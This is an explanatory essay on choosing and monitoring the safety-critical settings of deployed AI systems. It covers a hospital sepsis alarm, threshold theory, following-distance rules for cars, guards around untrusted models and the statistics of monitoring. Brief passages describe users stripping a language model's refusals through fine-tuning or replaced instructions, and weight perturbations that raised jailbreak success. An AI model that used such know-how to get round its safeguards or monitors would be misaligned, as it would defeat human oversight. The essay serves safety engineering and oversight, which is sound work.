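# Safety-critical parameters of deployed AI systems: which should be set and monitored, and by whom

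## What a safety-critical parameter is and who can set one

A deployed AI system includes a trained model, software that feeds it data, rules that turn its output into an action, and people who respond to that action or ignore it. People choose many of the system's settings, such as the risk score at which a hospital alarm sounds, the gap a car leaves to the vehicle ahead, and whether a chatbot's filter for dangerous requests is on. A *safety-critical parameter* is a quantity or switch in a deployed system whose value, if wrong, can lead to serious harm, either by itself or together with one foreseeable failure. People can usually change such a value without retraining the model, and often without telling anyone outside their organisation.

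### A sepsis alarm, item by item

Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and treatment does more good the earlier it starts. In December 2022, two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health switched on a sepsis alarm that runs on COMPOSER, a neural network. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the installation in enough detail to list nearly everything in it that has a value.

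The first parameters are the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusted to fit past patients' records. The network uses them to turn laboratory results, vital signs, age, sex, other illnesses and current medicines into a score for the risk of sepsis in the next four hours.

The next parameter is the *operating threshold*, the score above which the system acts. The team set it to reach 80% sensitivity, meaning that the alarm picks up 80% of real cases. The other 20% are *misses*, real cases on which the system fails to act. A *false alarm* is an action where there was no real case. In earlier tests at this sensitivity, about one alarm in five was right. A lower threshold would give fewer misses and more false alarms from the same network. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) reports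 that the network raised at least one alarm in the right period for 90.5% to 95.6% of septic emergency patients. The 80% therefore appears to count hourly readings, not patients, and whoever approves a threshold ought to ask which of the two its sensitivity figure counts.

Before applying the threshold, the system runs an input check that compares each new set of data with stored examples from training. If the resemblance falls short of a chosen confidence level, the system returns "indeterminate". In the emergency departments that Shashikumar and colleagues studied, it did so for 13.6–16.1% of readings from periods without sepsis and 6.5–9.9% of readings from periods with it. The check is a *condition for operation*, meaning the minimum that must be working or true for the system to be allowed to run. The developers concede that it is not obvious how a nurse should treat an "indeterminate"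 differently from a low score, so the fallback rule that would most naturally accompany the check was still undecided when they published.

The delays are easy to overlook. The software computes a score once an hour, and the message appears only when a nurse opens the patient's chart. Answering "no infection suspected" silences the alarm for that patient for 8 hours, and either of the other two answers silences it for 12. The 2021 evaluation assumed 6 hours of silence after every alarm, so its accuracy figures are for a slightly different alarm from the one the nurses got.

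The alarm is also limited to adults in the emergency department, excluding patients on comfort care and those whose sepsis treatment has begun. The software may only write a score into the record and show a message, and clinicians still order the antibiotics. The system logs each answer, as well as the cases (5.9%) in which a nurse closed the chart without giving one.

Finally, the team watches for *drift*, a change in inputs, population or model that alters what a fixed setting does. A dashboard compares the median of each input with upper and lower limits taken from the training data. The team also recomputes sensitivity and the share of alarms that are correct biweekly, and retrains the model if either falls below a preset minimum. Both are examples of a *safety performance indicator*, a measured quantity with a threshold that shows whether a safety claim still holds in use.

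Boussina and colleagues report that 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital after the alarm went live, compared with an expected 11.4%. The study compared outcomes before and after the launch, without randomisation. It did not measure how the alarm affected patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so it covers only one side of the tradeoff in setting the threshold.

### Why the weights are the wrong place to look

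A *setting* is a parameter that a person chooses directly. All of these items are settings except the weights, which training produces. The questions of who should set and monitor a value apply to settings.

The term "safety-critical parameters" can mislead here, because some researchers use it for a model's weights. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a weight more critical the more a language model's safety changes when someone alters it. They score each weight θᵢ as |σ(θᵢ) · ∂S/∂θᵢ|. S is the average probability that a second model, acting as judge, rates the answers to harmful requests as safe. The derivative is how steeply S changes with the weight, and σ, a standard deviation, represents how far the weight is likely to move. Adding random noise to the top-scoring 1% of weights in an 8-billion-weight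 Llama 3 model raised the success rate of attacks on one test set from 15.3% to 59.1%, while adding noise to a random 1% raised it only to 15.6%.

This still gives an approver nothing to approve, because one per cent of 8 billion parameters is 80 million numbers, none of which means anything when read alone. It is also doubtful that the critical set is stable. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) examined four earlier methods for finding a model's "safety region". They could not reproduce one of the methods, and ran each of the others with ten different sets of harmful questions. If a method had found a stable region, all ten runs would have returned the same components, an overlap of 1. For most combinations of method and model, the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72, and in one case it was 0.01. It fell further once they removed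 the components that ordinary tasks also use. They did not test the score of Qi and colleagues, which may do better. But the evidence that this score generalises is that the damage carried over to new sets of questions, which is weaker evidence than finding the same weights every time.

The difficulty goes beyond language models. A trained component takes its specification from its data, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), and no data set covers every input. Nobody knows how to write "there is a car in the picture" as a checkable property of a vision network. Verification therefore has to rely on testing. People can still inspect the system's measured behavior and the settings around the model.

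People often call those surroundings "guardrails". *New white paper* (2024), the University of York's announcement of its paper *AI Guardrails*, asks whether the idea is over-simplistic and looks to safety engineering for more specific controls, especially for general-purpose AI. The concern is fair, because saying that a system has a guardrail doesn't specify the score at which it blocks, what happens after a block, or who can turn it off. Each of those is a setting that a person can read, record and compare with last month's value.

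Safety engineering distinguishes between safety limits, protective settings and surveillance tests. Suppose an AI system adjusts the flow of a drug pump, and more than 10 units an hour could kill the patient. Ten is the *safety limit*, a value that must never be exceeded; if it is, operation stops. The automatic cut-off might act at 8, because the flow meter has some error and the pump takes time to slow. This lower value is the *protective setting*, at which a safeguard acts so that the system never reaches the limit. A *surveillance test* is a scheduled test or calibration of settings and safeguards, such as running the pump into a measuring flask every month to check that the meter and the cut-off still work.

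### Five families of parameter

Safety-critical parameters fall into five families. The sepsis alarm has members of all five.

| Family | In the sepsis alarm | In other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Action thresholds | Score that triggers the message | Similarity score at which face-matching software reports a match |
| Physical margins and delays | Hourly scoring; 8 or 12 hours of silence | Following distance of a car; time before a warning |
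| Limits on where and on what the system may act | Adults in two emergency departments; no power to order drugs | Roads, weather and speeds allowed to a driving system; files an AI agent may alter |
| Switches for safeguards | Input check on or off | Content filter or automatic braking on or off |
| Tolerances for monitoring | Dashboard limits; performance floor for retraining | Rise in error rate that prompts a review |

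Limits on where a system may act have a long history outside machine learning. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point to aircraft autopilots, which crews may use only within stated altitudes, speeds and weather, and to infusion pumps with set dose ranges and flow rates. With AI, the check on whether the system is within its limits may itself be unreliable. A car that may drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather needs some way to tell that it has begun to rain. The National Academies warn that if it relies on a trained vision system for that, the vision system's errors become errors in the limit. The limit is then looser in practice than the written one.

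### A first test for criticality

Not every parameter needs review by a committee. To decide which ones do, a reviewer can imagine changing a parameter's value, trace the effect towards a harm, and check whether anything else would stop it first.

The 8 hours of silence after "no infection suspected" is a safety-critical setting. If someone changed it to 24 hours and a nurse reasonably dismissed an alert at noon, the alarm would stay silent until noon the next day, even if the patient was worse and the score was climbing by evening. With the 8-hour setting, it could sound again from 8 p.m. Ordinary care, which was all these departments had before the alarm, might well catch the patient, but it is not independent of the alarm. Shashikumar and colleagues warn that a low score, which may reflect only missing data, can create a false sense of confidence, and a quiet alarm could do the same. A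 backstop counts in full only if it would work just as well with the setting wrong, and ordinary care might not.

The dashboard limits are a harder case. Widening them harms nobody that day, but it could lead to harm when combined with another foreseeable failure. If the laboratory changed how it reports a blood value, for example, the network would be using misleading numbers while the dashboard showed nothing unusual. The biweekly check of sensitivity ought to catch this problem, so the same limits would be more critical in a hospital without that check. How critical a value is depends on where it is used, and can change when someone removes a safeguard elsewhere. The number of reasons that the message displays probably fails the test, because it is hard to see how showing four reasons instead of five would lead to an injury.

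The test covers only the harms the tester thinks of, so engineers normally start with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could hurt someone. Nuclear regulators go further and apply formal written criteria.

### The system-safety objection

There is a serious case against listing parameters at all. Nancy Leveson, an engineer whose work shaped the field of system safety, writes that "Safety is a system property, not a component property" (quoted in *System safety engineering*, 2014). She told the magazine Control that accidents increasingly happen even though nothing failed, because of problems in the design and in how the parts interact.

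*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this to AI, using crime-prediction software as an example. The bias comes from police practice rather than from any value inside the model, so even if engineers adjust the model until its outputs meet some measure of fairness, police will still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-patrol. Those arrests then become the next round of training data.

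The same worry applies to the sepsis alarm. It scores patients hourly, shows its message when a nurse opens the chart, and stays silent for a period after an answer. Each setting is sensible on its own, but on a crowded night the three together could leave a deteriorating patient without an alert for a long time. A reviewer who checked each value separately would approve all three.

The reply, which draws on Leveson's own remedy, is that people can influence the interactions through settings. Her accident model, as *System safety* (2018) quotes her, moves the emphasis from preventing failures to enforcing constraints on behaviour. In a running system, a constraint must take a concrete form, very often a threshold, a delay, a permission or an interlock. Dobbe lists four ways in which control goes wrong: an unsafe action, a missing action, an action at the wrong time, and an action that lasts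 too long or stops too soon. A threshold affects whether an action is unsafe or missing, and a delay affects its timing and duration.

The reply works only if the analysis starts from a hazard, which Leveson defines as a state of the whole system that leads to an accident under worst-case conditions, and works back to the group of values that could produce it. In San Diego that would mean approving the threshold, the chart rule and the silences together. The reply also does not cover every case. Raising the threshold in the policing example would flag fewer places but leave the feedback between patrols and data intact. The setting that matters there is the limit on where the system may act, and it may be right not to let the system act anywhere.

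### Who can set a value, and four separate jobs

Five parties can influence a setting. The *developer* builds the system. The *integrator* fits it into a product or another organisation's software. The *deployer* runs it, the *user* works with it, and an *oversight body* can demand information, changes or a stop. In San Diego, one institution did most of the developing, integrating and deploying, which is unusual. Even there, the nurse using the system controls one setting, because the answer she picks determines whether it stays silent about that patient for 8 or 12 hours.

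With language models, more people can set safety-critical parameters. A developer may train a model to refuse certain requests, and an integrator may add standing instructions that rule out more. A user with direct access to the model can then replace those instructions, or train the model further until it no longer refuses. Manheim and Homewood classify this as circumventing a control, which they distinguish from never having had one.

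Deployers need to be able to set some values themselves, since a developer cannot know every site. *Statement 11* of the Australian government's AI standard recommends but does not require that agencies design systems so that staff can calibrate them at deployment where the initial setup parameters are critical to safety. It does require agencies to build in mechanisms for prevention, detection and intervention, including checks on inputs and outputs, fault monitoring, logs and a manual override.

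Responsibility for a parameter can be split into four jobs. Someone proposes a value, someone approves it, someone can change it, and someone monitors its effects. Who should hold each job is disputed, but the jobs are easy to distinguish. The San Diego team proposed 80% sensitivity. A review board approved the study, but that is not the same as approving the 80% value. Approving a value properly requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Changing it requires *change control*, which means rules on who may alter a setting, after what analysis, and who must be told.

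Changing a parameter and monitoring it correspond roughly to what Manheim and Homewood call control and oversight. Control acts before or during operation to prevent a failure, while oversight sets policy or reviews what has happened. They add that oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to some control. Someone who sees sensitivity fall but can't reach anyone able to change the threshold can only record the missed cases. The San Diego team connected monitoring to control by deciding in advance what level of performance would trigger retraining.

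Assigning responsibilities on paper is easier than carrying them out. England's National Health Service (NHS) has safety standards for digital products that require a clear division of accountability, but techUK (2026), a trade association, cites research that found only 25.6% of the digital health technologies deployed in NHS organisations were fully assured.

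## The theory of how a setting determines risk

Whoever approves a setting's value has to know what effect a different value would have. For some settings, theory gives an exact answer, but the answer depends on assumptions that may not hold in a real hospital or on a real road.

### A threshold is a cost ratio

Take an alarm whose score is a *calibrated* probability, which means that of all the patients who score 5%, about 5% turn out to be real cases. Let p be one patient's score, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, each compared with having got that patient right. If the alarm sounds, it is false with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_M. Sounding it is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_FA is no more than p × C_M, and rearranging gives the rule:

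act when p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

The right threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Someone who thinks a miss is 19 times as bad should set the threshold at 1/20, or 5%. Someone who thinks it is 9 times as bad should set it at 1/10, or 10%.

For example, suppose that out of 1,000 patients, 700 score 1%, 150 score 4%, 100 score 7% and 50 score 40%. If the scores are calibrated, those groups contain 7, 6, 7 and 20 real cases, 40 in all.

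| | Threshold 5% | Threshold 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 150 | 50 |
| Real cases found | 27 | 20 |
| Misses | 13 | 20 |
| False alarms | 123 | 30 |
| Total cost if a miss counts as 19 false alarms | 370 | 410 |
| Total cost if a miss counts as 9 false alarms | 240 | 210 |

Each threshold is the best choice under the ratio that produced it. Moving from 10% to 5% finds seven more cases and adds 93 false alarms, about 13 for each extra case. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a wasted blood test and an interruption to a nurse's round. No amount of data on these patients can settle that, and people who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about it. Choosing the threshold is therefore a value judgement, even if the person choosing considers it a technical matter.

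The rule also works backwards, so a threshold t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. Much classification software uses 50% by default, which implies that the two are equally bad, and that is implausible for sepsis. The San Diego team chose a sensitivity of 80% and not a ratio of harms, but its choice still implies a ratio. In earlier tests, about one alarm in five was right. If the score is calibrated, a patient exactly at the threshold is less likely to be septic than the average patient above it, so the threshold would be below about 20% and the implied ratio above about 4 to 1. Calculating the exact ratio would require the full distribution of scores.

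The derivation treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but the fortieth in a shift probably does more harm than the first, because by then staff have started to dismiss alarms. C_M is also easily overstated by entering the whole harm of untreated sepsis. An alarm prevents only the part that earlier treatment would have prevented, and only if somebody acts on it. Correcting either mistake raises the best threshold.

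### The same number in another ward

Suppose the hospital now switches the alarm on in a ward where 2% of patients have sepsis instead of 4%, while septic and non-septic patients each look just as they did before. The threshold stays at 5%. The network still scores patients as if 4% of them were septic, so its scores are too high. By Bayes's rule, the odds of sepsis at any given score are multiplied by (2/98) ÷ (4/96), or 0.49. A score of 5%, which used to mean odds of 1 to 19, now means odds of about 1 to 39, or a true probability of 2.5%. The threshold now implies that a miss is about 39 times as bad as a false alarm, although no one chose that ratio.

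Per 1,000 patients, the system finds 13 or 14 of the 20 sepsis cases and raises about 126 false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct falls from 18% to about 10%, but sensitivity stays at 67.5%. A team that tracked only sensitivity would miss this change, which is a good reason to track both figures, as the San Diego team does. If sepsis instead became twice as common, sensitivity would stay the same, but the number of missed cases per 1,000 patients would double from 13 to 26.

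Calibration can also worsen while prevalence stays the same, for instance when a laboratory changes its equipment. Retraining can have the same effect, because the new network may distribute its scores differently, so that the old threshold produces different error rates. Change control should therefore treat retraining as a change to the threshold, even if the number in the configuration file is the same. Detecting such drift in time is a separate statistical problem.

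### Limiting the error rate instead

Many institutions would find it easier to state a limit on errors than to declare what a missed case is worth. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a recipe for turning such a limit into a threshold. Let λ stand for how cautious the system is. For an alarm, a higher λ means a lower threshold. The hospital collects n past cases whose true answer it knows, and works out the loss on each case at each value of λ. The loss can be any measure of error that never exceeds some maximum B and never rises as λ rises. Write R(λ) for the average loss over the n cases and α for the limit. The hospital then picks the least cautious λ for which:

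n/(n+1) × R(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α

The result is that the expected loss on the next case is at most α.

For a sepsis alarm, the loss could be 1 for a missed case and 0 for a detected one, with only septic patients used for calibration. With 99 such patients and a limit of 10%, the condition becomes (misses + 1)/100 ≤ 0.10, so the hospital chooses the highest threshold that misses at most nine of them. With nine septic patients, the threshold must miss none. With eight, no threshold meets the condition, so the method defaults to the most cautious setting, which raises an alarm for every patient.

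The proof adds the next case to the n old ones and assumes that all of them are *exchangeable*, which according to *MultiRisk* (2025) means informally that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next case is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is the average over the whole set. A setting that keeps this average at or below α therefore does the same for the next case's expected loss. Nobody can compute that setting without seeing the next case, so the recipe uses the term B/(n+1) to give the unseen case the worst possible loss. This always results in a setting at least as cautious, and because extra caution never raises the loss, the next case's expected loss still stays at or below α.

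Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the recipe on images of gut polyps, defining the loss as the fraction of a polyp's pixels that the system failed to mark. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a limit of 10%, checked the result on the other 781, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the data. The average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. This is within the limit, as guaranteed, but the guarantee covers only the average loss. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average is taken over the draw of the calibration data as well as over the new case. Because the mean was so close to the limit relative to the spread, a large minority of the splits probably had losses above 10%. A hospital calibrates only once, and it cannot tell whether its own calibration data put its average loss above the limit.

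The definition of the loss needs the same scrutiny as the limit. A system that leaves a tenth of every polyp unmarked has the same average loss, 10%, as one that misses one polyp in ten completely, but a doctor would care a great deal about the difference.

The random splits also made the key assumption true, because the calibration images and the test images came from one pool. A hospital that calibrates on last year's patients can't be sure the assumption will hold for next year's. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the bound then grows from α to α plus B times a sum with one term for each calibration case. Each term is the total variation distance between that case's source and the new case's source, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any event. With 1,000 calibration cases and B equal to 1, a distance of one ten-thousandth per case raises the bound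 from 10% to 20%, and a distance of one thousandth raises it above 100%, where it is uninformative. The true miss rate may stay far below the bound, but someone approving the threshold can't rely on that. If the hospital knows how its mix of patients has changed, and the relation between a patient's data and the disease has not changed, it can restore the guarantee by reweighting the old cases.

The recipe also assumes that the loss never rises with caution. Misses satisfy this assumption, but the total cost in the table above does not, because lowering the threshold far enough adds more cost from false alarms than it removes from misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for some losses of this kind the recipe can fail almost as badly as possible, with an expected loss close to B. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) drops the assumption and obtains a looser bound, α + Kε, where K is how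 steeply the loss can change with the setting and ε is how far the chosen setting can move when one calibration case replaces another.

A limit on misses alone does not limit false alarms. Among the 1,000 invented patients, 40 are cases, so a 10% limit allows four misses. The group that scores 1% contains seven cases, too many to miss, so the hospital would have to sound the alarm for all 1,000 patients, 960 of them falsely. Including that group adds 693 false alarms to catch seven cases, or 99 for each. A committee that approved "no more than 10% missed" would have treated a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, quite possibly without knowing it. Choosing the limit, α, therefore still involves a value judgement.

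### The distance to the car ahead

Engineers can use physics to calculate a safety margin in metres. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposes a definition of careful driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It is intended to let engineers verify that a car drives carefully without billions of miles of test driving. Its simplest rule gives the smallest safe gap between two cars going the same way. The rule allows for a worst case in which the front car brakes hard and the rear car speeds up for a moment before it responds, then brakes rather gently.

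| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 1 s |
| a | Most the rear car may accelerate during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b_own | Least braking the rear car applies after that | 4 m/s² |
| b_lead | Hardest braking the rear car assumes of the front car | 8 m/s² |

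The gap, which counts as zero if the result is negative, is:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_own) − v_f² / (2 b_lead)

In the second before it responds, the rear car travels 20 + 1 = 21 m and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 m to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m, so the gap must be 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. With a response time of half a second, the required gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 m.

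The car measures the two speeds. The other four values are settings or assumptions, and some affect the required gap much more than others. Raising b_lead from 8 to 10 m/s² increases the gap by only 5 m, from 56.5 m to 61.5 m. But if the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet road, instead of the 4 m/s² in the formula, it needs 76.7 m, so a car that keeps 56.5 m is about 20 m short in the worst case. An approver with limited time should therefore check the value for the car's own braking first.

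Bigger margins take up more road space. If every car is 5 m long and keeps a 56.5 m gap, a lane carries about 1,170 cars an hour at this speed. With a 40.4 m gap, it carries about 1,590. Assuming that the car ahead might stop instantly (an infinite b_lead) requires 81.5 m and cuts the flow to about 830. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between soundness and usefulness, and they argue that regulation should set the values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, similarly treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

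Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car never hits the car in front if it starts at a safe distance and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too short. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the absence of collisions along the direction of travel with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. Both proofs assume that the front car brakes no harder than b_lead. They cannot show that 8 m/s² is the right value for b_lead, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that the rear car cannot determine how hard the car ahead can brake.

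### What IEEE 2846 settles about the numbers

The engineering association IEEE published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. For a list of common situations, such as following another vehicle or passing a pedestrian who may step out, it lists the properties of other road users that a developer must make assumptions about. These include b_lead from the gap formula. Slides that IEEE (2022) prepared three months before the standard was published express each assumption as a bound with a symbol in place of a number, such as that the lead vehicle's braking is no greater than some maximum. The slides also say that the methods for checking compliance include no pass or fail criteria for a given scenario.

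Two car makers could thus both take the lead car's braking into account, one assuming 6 m/s² and the other 10 m/s². In the example above, the first would keep a gap of 48.2 m and the second 61.5 m. The slides list only two existing rules that contain numbers. A German regulation allows developers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping classes any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

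Published research does not narrow the choice much. The same slides collect published figures for pedestrians' speed, and the maximum for someone crossing illegally at an intersection is 4.6 m/s in one source and 12.4 m/s in others, which is about the top speed of a world-record sprinter. A companion document, IEEE 3321, offers developers approaches to finding values or ranges, but it is only a recommended practice. According to the IEEE working group's web page (*WG*), 2846 does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and compliance with it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

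In May 2026 the group released an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, as an approved draft. It adds situations and kinds of road user. IEEE (2026) reports that the group's eight voting members that month were all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, and that regulators occasionally attended as observers. The standard lets companies choose the numbers, which matters because, although they know the engineering best, they also gain from shorter gaps and smoother rides.

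### Guards around an untrusted model

Separate software can enforce the gap rule by overruling a car's driving software. A learned planner proposes a movement, a small piece of conventional code checks the gap, and the car brakes if the gap is too short. This kind of checker is called a *guard*. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) builds its approach to AI around guards. It starts from a "viability domain", a region of operation in which the system stays safe. A nuclear reactor's guard can determine whether the reactor is inside this region from a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, without a detailed model of the core.

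The position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) applies the idea to learned components. Since nobody knows exactly how such a component works, engineers should treat it as an untrusted black box and use an external guard to check its behaviour while it runs. This appeals to approvers because the safety argument then depends on the guard rather than on 8 billion weights.

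The drug pump has a safety limit of 10 units an hour and a cut-off at 8. Suppose its meter can read up to 0.5 units an hour too low, and the flow can rise by at most 0.5 units an hour each second. When the meter shows 8, the true flow may be 8.5. If the guard checks the meter once a second and the pump needs another second to stop the rise, the flow can reach at most 8.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 9.5, which is within the limit whatever the AI controller does. If somebody lengthens the interval between checks to four seconds to save battery, the flow can reach 8.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 11, and the patient may die even though the cut-off is still set at 8. Because these limits don't depend on the controller's weights, the critical parameters are the cut-off, the interval between checks, the meter's error and the stopping time.

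Bloomfield and Rushby offer a reason from aviation to expect errors in these values. They trace accidents of modern aircraft to flaws in the software's safety requirements, and none to a failure to verify that the software met them. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in one sensor. If AI systems follow this pattern, a guard's limits will sometimes be wrong even though its code is usually correct.

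Guards also need trustworthy measurements, which this approach does not ensure. A car estimates the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead using machine-learned perception software. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that the accuracy of a picture of the world built this way cannot be assured. If the car estimates the front vehicle's speed as 20 m/s when it is really 15 m/s, the formula gives a safe distance of 56.5 m instead of the 67.4 m needed. The guard then approves a dangerous distance even though its calculation is correct. The margin can cover some of this error, but only if someone has quantified it, and IEEE 2846 leaves this error out.

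Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard may have to use AI, provided that it is different enough from the system it watches. The degree of difference greatly affects the risk. Suppose a model produces a dangerous output once in 100 requests, and its guard overlooks one dangerous output in 20. If the two fail independently, one request in 2,000 does harm. If they learned from similar data and the guard overlooks half of the model's dangerous outputs, one request in 200 does harm. Testing the guard on ordinary dangerous examples would still give a miss rate of one in 20, so the guard needs testing on the model's own failures.

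The idea is harder to apply to general-purpose language models. A pump has a dangerous flow rate, but no short list of measurements separates a safe answer from a harmful one, and Bloomfield and Rushby admit that correctness is hard even to specify for such systems. The guard becomes another model with a score and a threshold, and whoever sets the threshold must again consider the cost ratio. Bloomfield and Rushby still want governments to mandate external monitoring in high-risk uses, and they call aligning opaque models intractable. That is a strong claim for a two-page position paper with no experiment. The case for guards does not depend on it, since an external check is also useful around a well-trained model.

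The action a guard triggers must also be safe. Stopping a pump is safe only for as long as the patient can go without the drug, and a car that brakes hard for a phantom obstacle may be hit from behind. The action and its duration therefore need the same approval as the limit that triggers the action.

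## What the statistics of monitoring allow

Drift can make a well-chosen setting wrong, and how soon anyone notices depends on which signal they watch and how many cases they see.

### Six signals, from inputs to harms

The table lists the signals people can monitor in the sepsis alarm, earliest first. The delays are rough estimates for a hospital.

| Signal | Example | Who holds the data | Delay |
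|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Median blood values compared with the training data | Deployer | Hours |
| Scores | Share of patients scoring just below the threshold | Deployer, or whoever runs the model | Hours |
| Actions | Messages shown per shift | Deployer | A day |
| Human overrides | "No infection suspected" answers | Deployer | Days |
| Near misses | Nurse spots sepsis while the alarm is silent | Deployer, if staff report it | Days to weeks |
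| Harms | Organ failure or death after a miss | This hospital, the next one, or the family | Weeks to years |

The early signals are plentiful, but a change in them may be harmless. Overrides are ambiguous too, since a rise could mean that the alarm has become less accurate or that tired nurses are dismissing it unread. Harms are rare, come late, and often have several causes.

In *RAISE*, Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) describe live checks for AI in radiology. Software can confirm that a scan shows the right body part, flag uncertain outputs and track the distribution of outputs, while radiologists review a sample. They propose running these checks on the platform that hosts all of a hospital's AI products, because building them separately for each of the nearly 700 products then on the market would be too complex and costly.

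With general-purpose models, more parties each hold part of the data. According to *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), the company hosting a model can know which applications use it, the application's provider can see how people use it, and the people it affects may not know that AI was involved. A developer may also be able to read the model's reasoning or internal activity. When Stein and Dunlop wrote, companies reported AI incidents only through voluntary programmes, so nobody could reliably connect the early signals to the harms.

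### What a clean record proves

If a system's true rate of harm is p and cases are independent, the chance that it handles n cases without harming anyone is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate after n harmless cases is about 3/n. A claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 harmless cases. A single harm raises the requirement to about 4,700 cases. If staff notice only half of all harms, the requirement with no recorded harm doubles to about 6,000.

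The calculation also assumes that the system stayed the same throughout. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report on a 2024 seminar where participants discussed how companies build up a figure for "miles without a crash". A company first drives with a safety driver, then without one, and extrapolates from the total. After a crash, it may argue that the crash was a freak event or that the next software build has fixed the cause. If the new build drives differently, the earlier miles are weaker evidence about it. Participants suggested starting from a strong safety case and using the miles to update confidence in it. The result then depends on how good the safety case was.

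### Catching a change in the rate

Monitoring for a change requires a trip level, which is itself a setting. Suppose a hospital expects an AI system to stop its drug pumps unnecessarily five times a month, and investigates if the count reaches ten. If the stops occur independently at a steady average rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution. The monitor then trips wrongly in 3.2% of months, and if the rate doubles, it trips in 54% of them. Larger expected counts make the same kind of monitor much more useful:

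| Expected count | Trip level | Trips wrongly | Catches a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.9% | 14% |
| 5 | 10 | 3.2% | 54% |
| 20 | 30 | 2.2% | 96% |

The bottom row could represent four such hospitals pooling one month's counts, or one hospital adding up four months of its own counts, which means waiting four months for an answer. If the single hospital checks every month instead, it has a 79% chance of catching a doubled rate within two months, but also a 12% chance of at least one false alarm in any four months.

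Pooling counts across hospitals avoids the delay, but it can hide a local fault. If the rate doubles at only one of the four hospitals, the expected pooled count rises from 20 to 25, and the pooled monitor trips in 18% of months. That hospital's own monitor would trip in 54%. Pooled counts are therefore good for finding a fault that all sites share, such as a bad software update, but each site still needs its own count to find a local fault, such as a miscalibrated flow meter.

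A single deployer is unlikely to detect a pattern of rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 5,000 cases, a hospital with 2,000 cases a year has a 67% chance of seeing none that year and only a 6% chance of seeing two or more, which is about the least that would suggest a pattern. A developer with data from 100 such hospitals would expect 40 failures a year. The deployer should therefore monitor inputs, overrides and local error rates, and someone with pooled data should look for rare harms. The developer is the obvious candidate because it knows which version each site runs, but it also has a commercial reason to explain failures away. An oversight body doesn't have that conflict, but it would need the power to collect the data, and sites would have to count the same events in the same way.

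### Drift and control charts

Different kinds of drift affect different signals. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the same inputs carry the same risk, as when a hospital starts admitting older patients. In *label shift*, the condition becomes more or less common, as in the ward where sepsis was half as frequent. In *concept drift*, the same inputs come to carry a different risk, as when a new strain of bacteria puts patients with the same blood values in greater danger.

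Concept drift can occur without any change in the inputs. The model then receives the same mix of patients and returns the same mix of scores, so no sample of inputs and scores, however large, can reveal the drift without data on outcomes.

A *control chart* plots a measured quantity over time against limits that call for an investigation. The trip level of ten is a simple example, but it ignores everything before the current month. Three months with nine unnecessary stops each would never trip it. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the excess:

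S_new = max(0, S_old + count − k)

Here k is an allowance between the normal and the worrying rate. With k at 7 and a trip level of 5, each month of nine stops adds 2 to the total, so the chart trips in the third such month. At the normal rate of five stops a month, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 95 months, compared with once in 31 for the simple rule. It takes longer to catch a doubled rate, at 2.3 months on average compared with 1.8.

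### When the alarm changes the outcome

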